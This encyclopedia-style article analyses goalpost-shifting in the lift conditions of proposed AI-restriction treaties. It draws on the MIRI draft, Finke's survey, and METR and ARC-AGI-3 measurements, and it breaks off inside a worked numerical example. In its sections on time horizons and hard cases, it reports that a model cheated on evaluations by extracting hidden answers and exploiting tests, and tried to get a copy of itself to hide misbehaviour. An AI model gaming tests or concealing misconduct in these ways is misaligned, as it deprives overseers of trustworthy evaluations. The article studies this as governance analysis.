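# Goalpost-shifting in the conditions for lifting AI restrictions

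## Lift conditions in proposed AI agreements and who would judge them

Goalpost-shifting means changing what a condition requires after others have relied on it, in order to delay or avoid the promised result. In AI governance, the concern is about a kind of treaty that researchers and campaigners have proposed but no state has signed. States would restrict the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and would relax the restriction once the world had met certain conditions. Someone would have to decide when the conditions had been met, and if the states or companies that decide also benefit from delay, they have a reason to keep saying that they haven't been.

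Such restrictions usually target training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Drafters like compute because AI chips are expensive, specialised and made in a handful of factories, so inspectors could plausibly track them. The most detailed text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval for runs above 10²². The ban would already rule out a run the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which they put at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips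 or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research on better training methods, which would let a smaller run reach the same capability.

A lift condition is a stated requirement that should relax or end a restriction once it is met. The judge, who decides whether the condition is met, could be a court, a committee or two governments. An incumbent already has the advantage and a say in how the condition is defined or judged, while an outsider stays restricted or excluded until the judge is satisfied. The MIRI draft shows how a cap can create both incumbents and outsiders. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10²⁴ line by mid-2025, and the draft lets people keep using them but forbids anyone to train another. This puts a country or company that owns one of those models, and whose government is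 among the judges, in a very different position from one with no such model and no government among the judges.

The effect of a lift condition also depends on the default, which is what happens if nobody decides. Even with the same lift condition, a cap that lasts until somebody lifts it requires those who want to resume development to win agreement, while a cap that expires unless somebody renews it puts that burden on those who want to keep it.

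Governments have not come close to writing down lift conditions or who would judge them. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, printed the key passages from both governments, which match almost exactly, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither passage restricts AI, so neither has a restriction that could be lifted. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Scott Bessent's agenda for the dialogue covered practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and the incident channel. According to Bessent's account in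 Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the two presidents agreed on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained that understanding, and it quotes Trump as opposing anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

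As of late November 2026, no known official text, from this dialogue or any other, contains a condition for lifting restrictions on frontier AI. Any claim about how states would treat such a condition is therefore a forecast, which has to rely on unofficial drafts and on how states have behaved after making other conditional promises.

### The conditions proposed so far

The best-known pair of conditions comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition is to stay until the public strongly supports lifting it and there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey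 Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon among the early signatories, and the statement's site later showed 71,390 signatures.

Read as law, the phrase "not lifted before" makes scientific consensus and public support necessary for lifting the prohibition, but not sufficient. A government could keep the prohibition after both conditions were met without breaking any promise. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions are met, or how to measure them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Broad consensus might require that 38 percent to fall to 20 percent, or to 5, or it might require the 10 percent figure to fall instead. Two honest people could look at the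 same survey and disagree about whether the condition holds.

It is understandable that a sentence both Bannon and Hinton could sign doesn't specify a polling method. The organisers say its purpose was to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. The wording would become a problem if negotiators copied it into a treaty.

Scher and colleagues present their agreement as a picture of what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice, and they go further in saying what would end it. Their list has four items:

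- a strong field of alignment research (alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds "with due caution"

They say the conditions for lifting "may include" these, and call the exact details open to debate. World leaders might also want to require progress on unemployment, concentration of power, geopolitical destabilisation and misuse. In a later passage on the plan's final stages, they list much the same problems and add that the list "could look different" once people know more about how superintelligence would be built.

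That flexibility is defensible, since it would be odd to fix in 2025 what counts as proof in 2045. But a party that wanted to wait could always cite unemployment or the concentration of power as a reason, because no society has ever fully solved either.

The alignment conditions have a separate problem, which would arise even if everyone acted in good faith. Researchers build their track record on models below the cap, but Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels, where humanity could not recover from a failure. A sceptic can therefore accept every result in the record and still doubt that it applies to more advanced systems. The sceptic may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether the doubt comes from a worried scientist or from a government that likes its current lead.

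### Who decides under the MIRI draft

Because these conditions are so open-ended, whether restrictions are lifted depends mostly on who judges if the conditions have been met. Five of the fifteen articles in the draft agreement appended to the MIRI paper together determine who that is.

Article III creates an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two. Every proactive decision of the Council requires consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council handles daily work such as tracking chips and updating definitions. The Council appoints and can recall the body's Director-General, and each Council member can veto the body's decisions.

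The same article gives the Director-General one power to act alone. If inaction would pose a security risk, they can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues evidently have emergency tightening in mind, but either superpower can stop a new restriction from lasting by withholding its approval, just as it can block a loosening.

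Article IV allows partial relaxation. The Technical Body may modify the thresholds through the Article III procedure. It may also authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities the Director-General considers safe, and these can include runs above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Both powers remain subject to the veto. The draft permits runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in principle, but an American and a Chinese inspector must both give written approval at the site, even if the laboratory is in a third country such as Brazil or France.

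Under Article XIV, amendments take effect when the Council reaches consensus on them. Other parties can send recommendations, which the Council must consider but "is not obligated to adopt". The Council also convenes a review conference every three years and invites everyone, but the article gives the conference no power to make amendments.

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition taken from older arms control treaties. During the twelve months' notice, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions under Article XII, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if it appears to be working towards superintelligence. Withdrawal therefore does not leave a state free to start training if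 it concludes that the judges are stalling.

None of the fifteen articles contains the list of lift conditions. The alignment track record, the consensus on methods and the other conditions appear only in the main text of the paper, as commentary on how the agreement might end. MIRI's article-by-article summary has no such list either. Some other measures in the agreement do have stated end conditions, but the central restriction, on training, does not. Article XII obliges a state that takes Protective Actions to publish the conditions under which it will stop, and to commit to stopping once they are met. Article VI halts chip production at unmonitored plants until the Technical Body declares that acceptable monitoring is in place.

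Because the Council decides by consensus, one member can block any relaxation, whether a higher threshold, a carve-out or an amendment. It would only have to decline to agree. It would not need to reinterpret a term or add a requirement, because the text sets no requirements for the others to meet. Enlarging the Council would not obviously help, since each new member would add another veto. Scher and colleagues recognize part of this trade-off, remarking that the agreement is most flexible when few parties have to consent to changes.

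They want relaxation to be hard because a mistake could be final. They argue that humanity could probably survive most dangers from advanced AI, but that a misaligned superintelligence could disempower people permanently, leaving nobody able to reimpose the cap. Keeping restrictions too long would forgo medicine, growth and convenience, but only for as long as the delay lasts, so the rules should lean heavily against lifting them too early. They see the agreement's resilience to "short-term pressures to relax thresholds" as a strength of the consensus rule, and they want the agreement to allow a halt of decades even if leaders later came to think a shorter one acceptable. In their notes on Article XIV, they also warn that overzealous actors could impose misguided restrictions for little or no benefit, and they propose careful review as the answer.

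For anyone who accepts the premise about irreversibility, this is a strong argument for a high bar and a cautious judge, but a weaker one for leaving the bar out of the treaty. A member can veto a lift just as easily because the cap suits it as because the danger remains, and without a written condition the other parties have no standard to hold it to. A serious objection is that nobody yet knows what the right standard is, and that a bad one written down now could force a premature lift later. Some designs postpone writing the conditions for this reason.

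There is also more choice about who judges than the MIRI paper may suggest. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same compute limits and unlimited duration, and its articles also lack lift conditions. But its Executive Council has 15 members, five of them permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected, and can change the thresholds by majority vote. No single state could therefore block a higher cap, although carve-outs need a two-thirds vote. A single party could still block a formal amendment, which needs either acceptance by every party or a Council recommendation that no party rejects within 90 days.

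The proposals also differ on the default for individual training runs. In the website's draft, but not in the MIRI paper, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, which makes the rule much weaker, but the applicant can appeal against excessive delay.

### Finke's survey and his test of condition types

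*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), by Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, is the most direct attempt to work out what lift conditions should look like. Finke assumes a compute cap much like MIRI's, agreed to by the NATO states and China. He separates relaxation conditions, for raising the cap, from termination conditions, for ending the agreement permanently. He treats termination as a special case of relaxation, because a cap raised far enough no longer restrains anyone.

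He first looked for precedents in four treaties on nuclear arms or missile defence (the START arms-reduction treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the newer treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons), as well as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the ban on biological weapons, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None of them sets criteria that would end the whole treaty once met. They mostly have rules for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. Some have end dates, but these don't depend on whether the danger has passed. START, for example, ran for 15 years with an option to extend by five.

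The sample is small, and Finke chose it for its resemblance to AI risk, so it cannot show that such clauses are unworkable. It also concerns whole treaties, so some treaty may lift one of its restrictions once a stated test is met. Still, negotiators would look to these agreements first, and they would find no model clause in them.

Finke then proposes four desiderata for a good condition:

- Accuracy: the condition should track whether the risks have really fallen, even when people are trying to manipulate the answer.
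- Verifiability: it should be unambiguous when the condition has been met, and all signatories should be able to trust the evidence.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state whose assessment changes should keep a plausible way out, because otherwise it may refuse to sign, or sign and cheat.
- Precedent: states will trust a type of condition more if it has worked before.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on his assumptions that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic gains from eventually going ahead. Governments less convinced of the danger would care relatively more about the other three criteria. He then grades seven types of condition.

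| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI incidents for some period | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A shared global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
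| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Deference to a later specification | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

These grades are Finke's own judgment, made without a scoring procedure, and they are sometimes inconsistent (he rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text and medium in his table), so the overall pattern is more useful than any single grade. He rates only progress in preparedness as high for accuracy, and he does not rate it high for verifiability. He uses "preparedness" to mean safety research plus society's ability to absorb AI's effects, which is roughly what the MIRI list describes. Conditions that are easy to check, such as a calendar date, are much less informative about whether it is safe to proceed.

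His examples of preparedness tests show why. Signatories could appoint a council of experts and ask it for the probability that unrestricted development would cause human extinction within, say, 25 years. But a signatory might weigh the risks differently from the council, or be more cautious, and would resent being bound by the answer. Signatories could instead require a concrete demonstration, such as a capable model that withstands attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes one safety system that went through some 3,000 hours of such testing without any tester defeating it on all ten test cases, but when its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Signatories who had relied on the first result would have been wrong, even though it was clear and verifiable.

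Finke grades "deference to a later specification" as not applicable on accuracy and verifiability, because both depend on what the later body writes. It is still the core of his recommendation, under which a new organisation would propose the conditions during an initial five-year term.

He worries that actors would manipulate the conditions, either to lift the cap or to keep it. Companies with money at stake would work to satisfy a condition whatever its purpose. Other actors, he writes, may spend resources to keep the agreement in place even after safe and beneficial development has become possible. If the condition were an absence of AI incidents, such an actor could stage some. If the condition were a global project that had to include a particular state, that state could delay lifting the cap by staying out.

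## What counts as moving the goalposts

Goalpost-shifting means changing what the facts must show before a restriction is lifted. Staging an AI incident to keep a cap in place, as Finke fears some actors might, is different because it tampers with the facts themselves.

A party moves the goalposts when it promises to lift a restriction once a condition is met, others rely on that promise, and it then changes what the condition requires in order to delay or avoid keeping the promise. Others rely on the promise when they sign the agreement, stop a training run or let inspectors count their chips. Changing the terms before anyone has relied on the promise is ordinary bargaining.

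Whether a change is legal doesn't determine whether it counts as moving the goalposts. A council that amends a condition to escape its promise is moving the goalposts even if a treaty gives it full power to amend. Motive is hard to establish because nobody can observe it. An honest amendment, made because new information shows that the condition no longer serves its agreed purpose, can have exactly the same wording as one made to escape a promise.

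### The parts of a condition and the ways to move them

A hypothetical agreement might keep powerful AI models inside monitored facilities, but lift that restriction for any model with a "50% time horizon" below 24 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculates this measure. METR first estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying professionals to attempt them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish much faster.

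A clause like this has six parts:

| Part | What it settles | In the invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The quantity that matters | 50% time horizon on software tasks |
| Threshold | The value a model must reach | Below 24 hours |
| Measurement procedure | How evaluators obtain the value | METR's tasks, test software and scoring rules |
| List of requirements | What else must be true | Nothing else |
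| Judge | Who decides | A committee of the parties |
| Decision rule | How the judge gets from evidence to a verdict | Majority vote within 90 days, on the best estimate |

Raising the bar means changing the threshold to make restrictions harder to lift. Because this clause lifts restrictions on weaker models, raising the bar would mean lowering the number, say from 24 hours to 12. This is the easiest kind of goalpost-shifting to spot, since anyone can compare the old number with the new one.

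Reinterpretation keeps the wording but changes what a term means or how evaluators take the measurement. If the clause specified only "time horizon on software tasks", for example, the parties could argue about whose tasks to use. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks on METR's updated suite that take a person about a working week. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents had a success rate of 46 percent on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours, and 35 percent on those of four to eight. So a company's agents could be well over the 24-hour threshold on METR's tasks but well under it on the company's own. The comparison is rough because OpenAI tracked its researchers' everyday use of agents rather than testing a single model.

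One way to move the goalposts is to add requirements. The committee might accept the horizon and then ask for a security audit as well. North Macedonia faced something similar while trying to join the European Union.

A party can also keep the requirements and change who judges whether they have been met, by appointing new committee members or moving the decision from engineers to ministers. The organisation that takes the measurements usually isn't the judge. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, it noted that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Someone else has to decide whether a threshold has been met, and a government could replace them without changing METR's results.

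Finally, the judge can put off ruling indefinitely by commissioning more studies or postponing the vote. If the restriction continues by default, this has the same effect as a refusal, but nobody has to defend it. A deadline in the decision rule helps only if the judge can't keep extending it, which the agency in the website version of the MIRI treaty could do. The written condition stays the same, but anyone who signs such a clause relies on getting an answer. A judge who withholds one has in effect added a requirement that the judge be willing to rule.

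### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same test software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

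The result depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Best estimate below 24 hours? | Whole interval below 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No | No |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | No | No |

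METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

Under the invented clause, whoever picks the scoring rule decides whether the restriction lifts, and neither side would need to lie to defend its choice. OpenAI could point out that METR's standard rule gives 11.3 hours. A government that wanted to keep the restriction could reply that a model able to break into the answer key is showing the kind of skill the restriction is meant to guard against.

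On the substance, the government has a point. Counting cheating as failure is a sensible way to avoid overstating what a model can do. But in a clause that lifts restrictions on weaker models, it rewards cheating, because a model that cheats more gets a lower horizon. Counting it as success isn't much better, since finding the answer to a long task doesn't show that the model could have done the work. The parties should have settled this before they signed, but they may well not have thought of it.

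Deciding which runs broke the rules is an earlier step that also involves discretion. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. A committee could leave the scoring rule unchanged and still dispute those decisions.

The last column shows that the committee could also reach a refusal by changing the decision rule and leaving the 24-hour figure untouched. The invented clause uses the best estimate. If the committee required 95 percent confidence instead, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail under every scoring rule, because even the most favourable interval extends to 40 hours. A cautious committee could reasonably want that level of confidence, but it should have required it from the beginning.

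The 24-hour threshold is also hard to measure. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used, so a committee that preferred not to rule on a model near the line could truthfully say that no good measurement existed. METR published revised tests in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, which may make 24 hours reliably measurable. But the parties would then have to agree whether "METR's time horizon" in their treaty meant the suite that existed when they signed or the one METR uses now.

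### One model, two benchmark scores

The same thing can happen without cheating. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, passes the model's moves back and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter.

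The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. With both set to "high", the gap is wider, at 54.8 percent on the Standard harness and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter.

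If a treaty clause depended on whether a model scored above 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3 but didn't specify the harness, the same model could fall on either side of the threshold. ARC Prize says that one harness compares models under identical conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. Someone drafting a safety clause would probably want the second, since it is closer to how people will use the model, though the first is better for ranking companies fairly.

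Scores also quickly lose the labels showing which procedure produced them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. If journalists can confuse two procedures by accident within days, a government with a reason to confuse them could do so over a ten-year treaty.

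ARC Prize has gone further than most evaluators in limiting its own discretion. Its published testing policy requires staff and board members with an interest in a lab to recuse themselves from decisions about it, and outside academics review the methods. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run on the semi-private tasks used for these tests, but the two headline runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000. ARC Prize may have had good reasons for exceeding the cap, and it published the costs itself. Under a treaty, though, a judge who waived a rule for one party and enforced it against another would be moving the goalposts, even if the text of the rule stayed the same.

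### Four tests for telling shifting from honest revision

Outsiders cannot see motives, so they have to go by visible signs. Four questions seem useful, though each can lead to the wrong answer.

**Did new information arrive?** Someone revising a condition honestly should be able to name something the parties did not know when they agreed to it, and explain why it matters to the condition's purpose. The rate of cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify. But AI research produces new information every week, so anyone looking for a pretext will find one. A government that had already decided not to lift its restrictions could cite that finding, which is both new and true, and switch to whichever scoring rule gave the answer it wanted. An honest correction also doesn't always need new information about AI. In March 2026, METR corrected its published time horizons because it had found a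 mistake in its statistical method.

**Would the reviser make the same change against its own interest?** Usually nobody can test this directly, but a party's record helps. If it has only ever found problems with a test when the result went against it, that is some evidence that it would not. Even so, a self-interested reviser can be right. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected in July to the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. With its own settings, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The company probably would not have published this if the settings had cut the score by two-thirds.

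The argument was nonetheless good, and the judge, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, largely accepted it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built specially for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He also acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue".

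**Did the requirement change just before someone met it?** It looks bad to change a requirement that has stood for five years a month before someone meets it, but people often discover a test's flaws only when someone is about to pass it. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that the next version should have stronger network isolation, and should test separately what a model can do from outside the network and once inside.

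There were reasons to make the test harder, although the institute's doing so after a model passed looks damning on timing alone. A technical error had given the models more access to internal systems than they should have had, and a test that strong models pass every time can't distinguish between them. Similarly, METR added its 16-hour warning on 8 May 2026, the same day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

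A revision that also binds the party making it is some evidence of good faith, because that party gives something up. If the Executive Council in MIRI's draft lowered the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, the new limit would apply to the United States and China as much as to Brazil. But a country that already had several models above the new limit would lose much less than a country with none. A revision that binds only one side can also be honest, as when the United States rewrote its chip export thresholds after Nvidia had designed chips for China to fit just under the old ones.

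Timing is probably the weakest of these signs, because parties tend to revise conditions late whether or not they are honest. A party's willingness to accept a result that hurts it would be the most informative sign, but the hardest to observe under a treaty with only one decision about lifting restrictions. Outsiders can at least check from the text whether a change binds the party making it, provided they also ask what each party already owns.

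### Hard cases

Some revisions are difficult to classify even when all the facts are public.

Some conditions are added because of a risk that nobody knew about at signing. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The 24-hour clause has no requirement about honesty, so a committee that added one would be changing the list after others had relied on it. Few people would call that a trick. It would look much worse if the committee cited only "concerns" and never specified what evidence would resolve them. An honest addition should include the evidence needed to satisfy it.

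METR found the model's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. This makes sense as a research judgment, but a developer could never satisfy a treaty committee that reasoned the same way, because visible misbehaviour and its absence would both count against the model. METR thinks that deep access to a company's internal systems would be necessary to tell whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better. A committee acting in good faith would ask for that access, which a developer can provide.

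Another hard case is a term that was vague from the start. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its AI research. It is a trigger rather than a lift condition, but the problem of interpretation is the same. In November 2026 METR published results from more than two months of work with Anthropic's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main figures. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put the boost to their own work as high as 12 times, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

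It is unclear whether "dramatic" includes twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the threshold "has already been crossed", according to a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If Anthropic answered that it had always meant three times as fast, critics would accuse it of moving the goalposts, and it could reply that it had never defined the threshold. Both would have a point. The best evidence of what the term meant would be what the company had told people before the result came in and how it had applied the term in the past. Without such a record, the fault lies mostly in the drafting, and whoever interprets the term can choose its meaning. The same sort of freedom kept arguments about the sanctions on Iraq going for years. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR it removed most of the evidence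 METR found most useful, so outsiders can't easily check a reading of the term against the facts.

In the remaining case, somebody meets the letter of a condition but not its purpose. Suppose a developer notices that cheating counts as failure, and leaves its model's cheating uncorrected because this keeps the horizon under 24 hours. The model then satisfies the clause because it cheats. A committee that refused to lift the model's restrictions would depart from the text to protect its purpose.

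The committee could also honour the clause this once and amend it for later models. That would do more for trust, since the developer met the terms as written, and it is probably the right choice when the committee can reimpose the restriction. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, nobody could take the model back, and refusing would be easier to defend. Even then, the committee should publish its reason and apply the new reading to models from its own members' countries.

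### Redefining intelligence

People often complain that sceptics move the goalposts whenever AI passes another test of "real" intelligence. That may be a fair criticism of how the sceptics argue, but it is usually a different issue from changing the conditions for lifting AI restrictions, because the sceptics had not promised anything.

ARC Prize is already considering what its next benchmark should measure, but this does not count as moving the goalposts. It had expected the number of moves needed to solve a game to remain a dividing line between people and AI. With the Provider Adapter, Astra then used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, and ARC Prize acknowledged that it had been wrong. It still does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.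 But it had said at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it has not withdrawn anything it had offered OpenAI.

ARC Prize has also made a promise, and the standard for that is stricter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) committed it to running its Grand Prize competition until somebody produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85 percent on an earlier version of the benchmark. OpenAI's o3, which was not open source, scored 75.7 percent at the cheaper of two settings. Even if it had scored 90 percent, ARC Prize could have withheld the prize without moving the goalposts, because openness and efficiency were among the stated terms. But entrants who had spent months on the problem would have had a real grievance if ARC Prize had asked for 95 percent after an open and efficient system reached 85.

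## Who gains from moving a condition, and in which direction

ARC Prize would gain very little by cheating its entrants. A government that leads in AI could gain a lot by keeping its rivals under a cap, and this is the main reason to expect goalpost-shifting in a treaty. The argument has four premises:

- The incumbent profits for as long as the restriction lasts.
- The outsider pays to meet the condition before it gets anything in return.
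- The incumbent decides whether the outsider has met the condition, or can block the decision.
- Breaking the promise costs the incumbent little.

An incumbent that loses money under a restriction has no selfish reason to prolong it. An outsider that pays only on delivery can walk away from a bad deal. An independent judge decides in place of the incumbent, and a large enough penalty keeps the incumbent honest even when delay would otherwise be profitable.

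### Hold-up, time inconsistency and the ratchet effect

A party that meets its conditions first risks what economists call hold-up. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the classic account in 1978, using a printer who installs a press to serve one publisher. Before installing it, the printer can refuse a bad price. Afterwards, the publisher can push the price down almost to what the press would earn from its next-best customer, and the printer will still accept. An outsider that has moved its chips into monitored buildings and shown inspectors around its laboratories is in much the same position, and countries can't escape the problem by merging, as firms can.

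An incumbent may also promise sincerely and later want to break its word. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in a 1977 paper on what economists now call time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants inventors to expect patents so that they will invent. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anybody could copy it, so the government's best plan changes even though it has learned nothing new. Inventors who see this coming will invent less. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments often do better by following fixed rules than by choosing the best action each time. Similarly, a promise to lift a cap encourages outsiders to accept inspections and pay for safety work, and once they have done so, the incumbent has less need to keep the promise.

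Good performance can count against the outsider too. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that Soviet factories that met or exceeded their targets got higher ones in later years, which gave their managers less reason to try hard. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled this effect mathematically, with an enterprise that plans over many periods and weighs the reward for doing better now against the harder targets that will follow. An AI laboratory that could easily pass a safety test could face a similar choice. It might prefer to pass narrowly, because the judge might see an easy pass as evidence that the test was too easy.

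A judge can move a condition in good faith. Bhaskar notes that a firm installing new equipment has to learn what a reasonable work standard is. Using what it learns is efficient, but still weakens workers' incentive to work hard today. Laffont and Tirole (1988) argue more generally that because contracts are costly to write and the future is hard to foresee, some people end up with discretion and can use whatever the others reveal. Inspections under an AI treaty would reveal a great deal that could be used this way.

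Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which ratchet effects were substantial without competition but nearly vanished with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. In an ordinary labour market, a worker whose employer keeps raising the target can look for another employer, but an outsider under a global treaty has only one judge. Under the MIRI draft, it wouldn't be free to train even if it withdrew.

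### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the incentives easier to follow. Suppose that meeting the condition costs the outsider 40 and that a lift is worth 100 to it. Assume for now that the outsider gets nothing if the incumbent shifts the condition. If *p* is the chance of a shift, the outsider can expect

100 × (1 − *p*) − 40

from complying. This is positive only if *p* is below 60 percent, so an outsider that thinks a shift more likely than that won't comply.

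Suppose the incumbent gains 30 units of value from each year of delay and loses 50 units, once, through damage to its reputation when it shifts a condition. A shift that adds one year of delay leaves it 20 units worse off, while one that adds two years leaves it 10 units better off. It breaks even at 20 months of added delay.

A one-off reputational penalty therefore can't deter an open-ended delay. Doubling the penalty to 100 only moves the break-even point to 40 months. To deter delays of any length, the penalty would have to grow by more than 30 for every year that the incumbent stalls. The penalty also depends on other people recognising the shift. If the incumbent halves the penalty by passing the shift off as an honest revision, even a one-year delay benefits it, since it gains 30 and loses 25.

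The incumbent usually wants something from the outsider too. Suppose the outsider's compliance is worth 80 to the incumbent, because inspections reassure it that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model.

| What happens | Outsider gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider complies, incumbent lifts on time | 100 − 40 = 60 | 80 |
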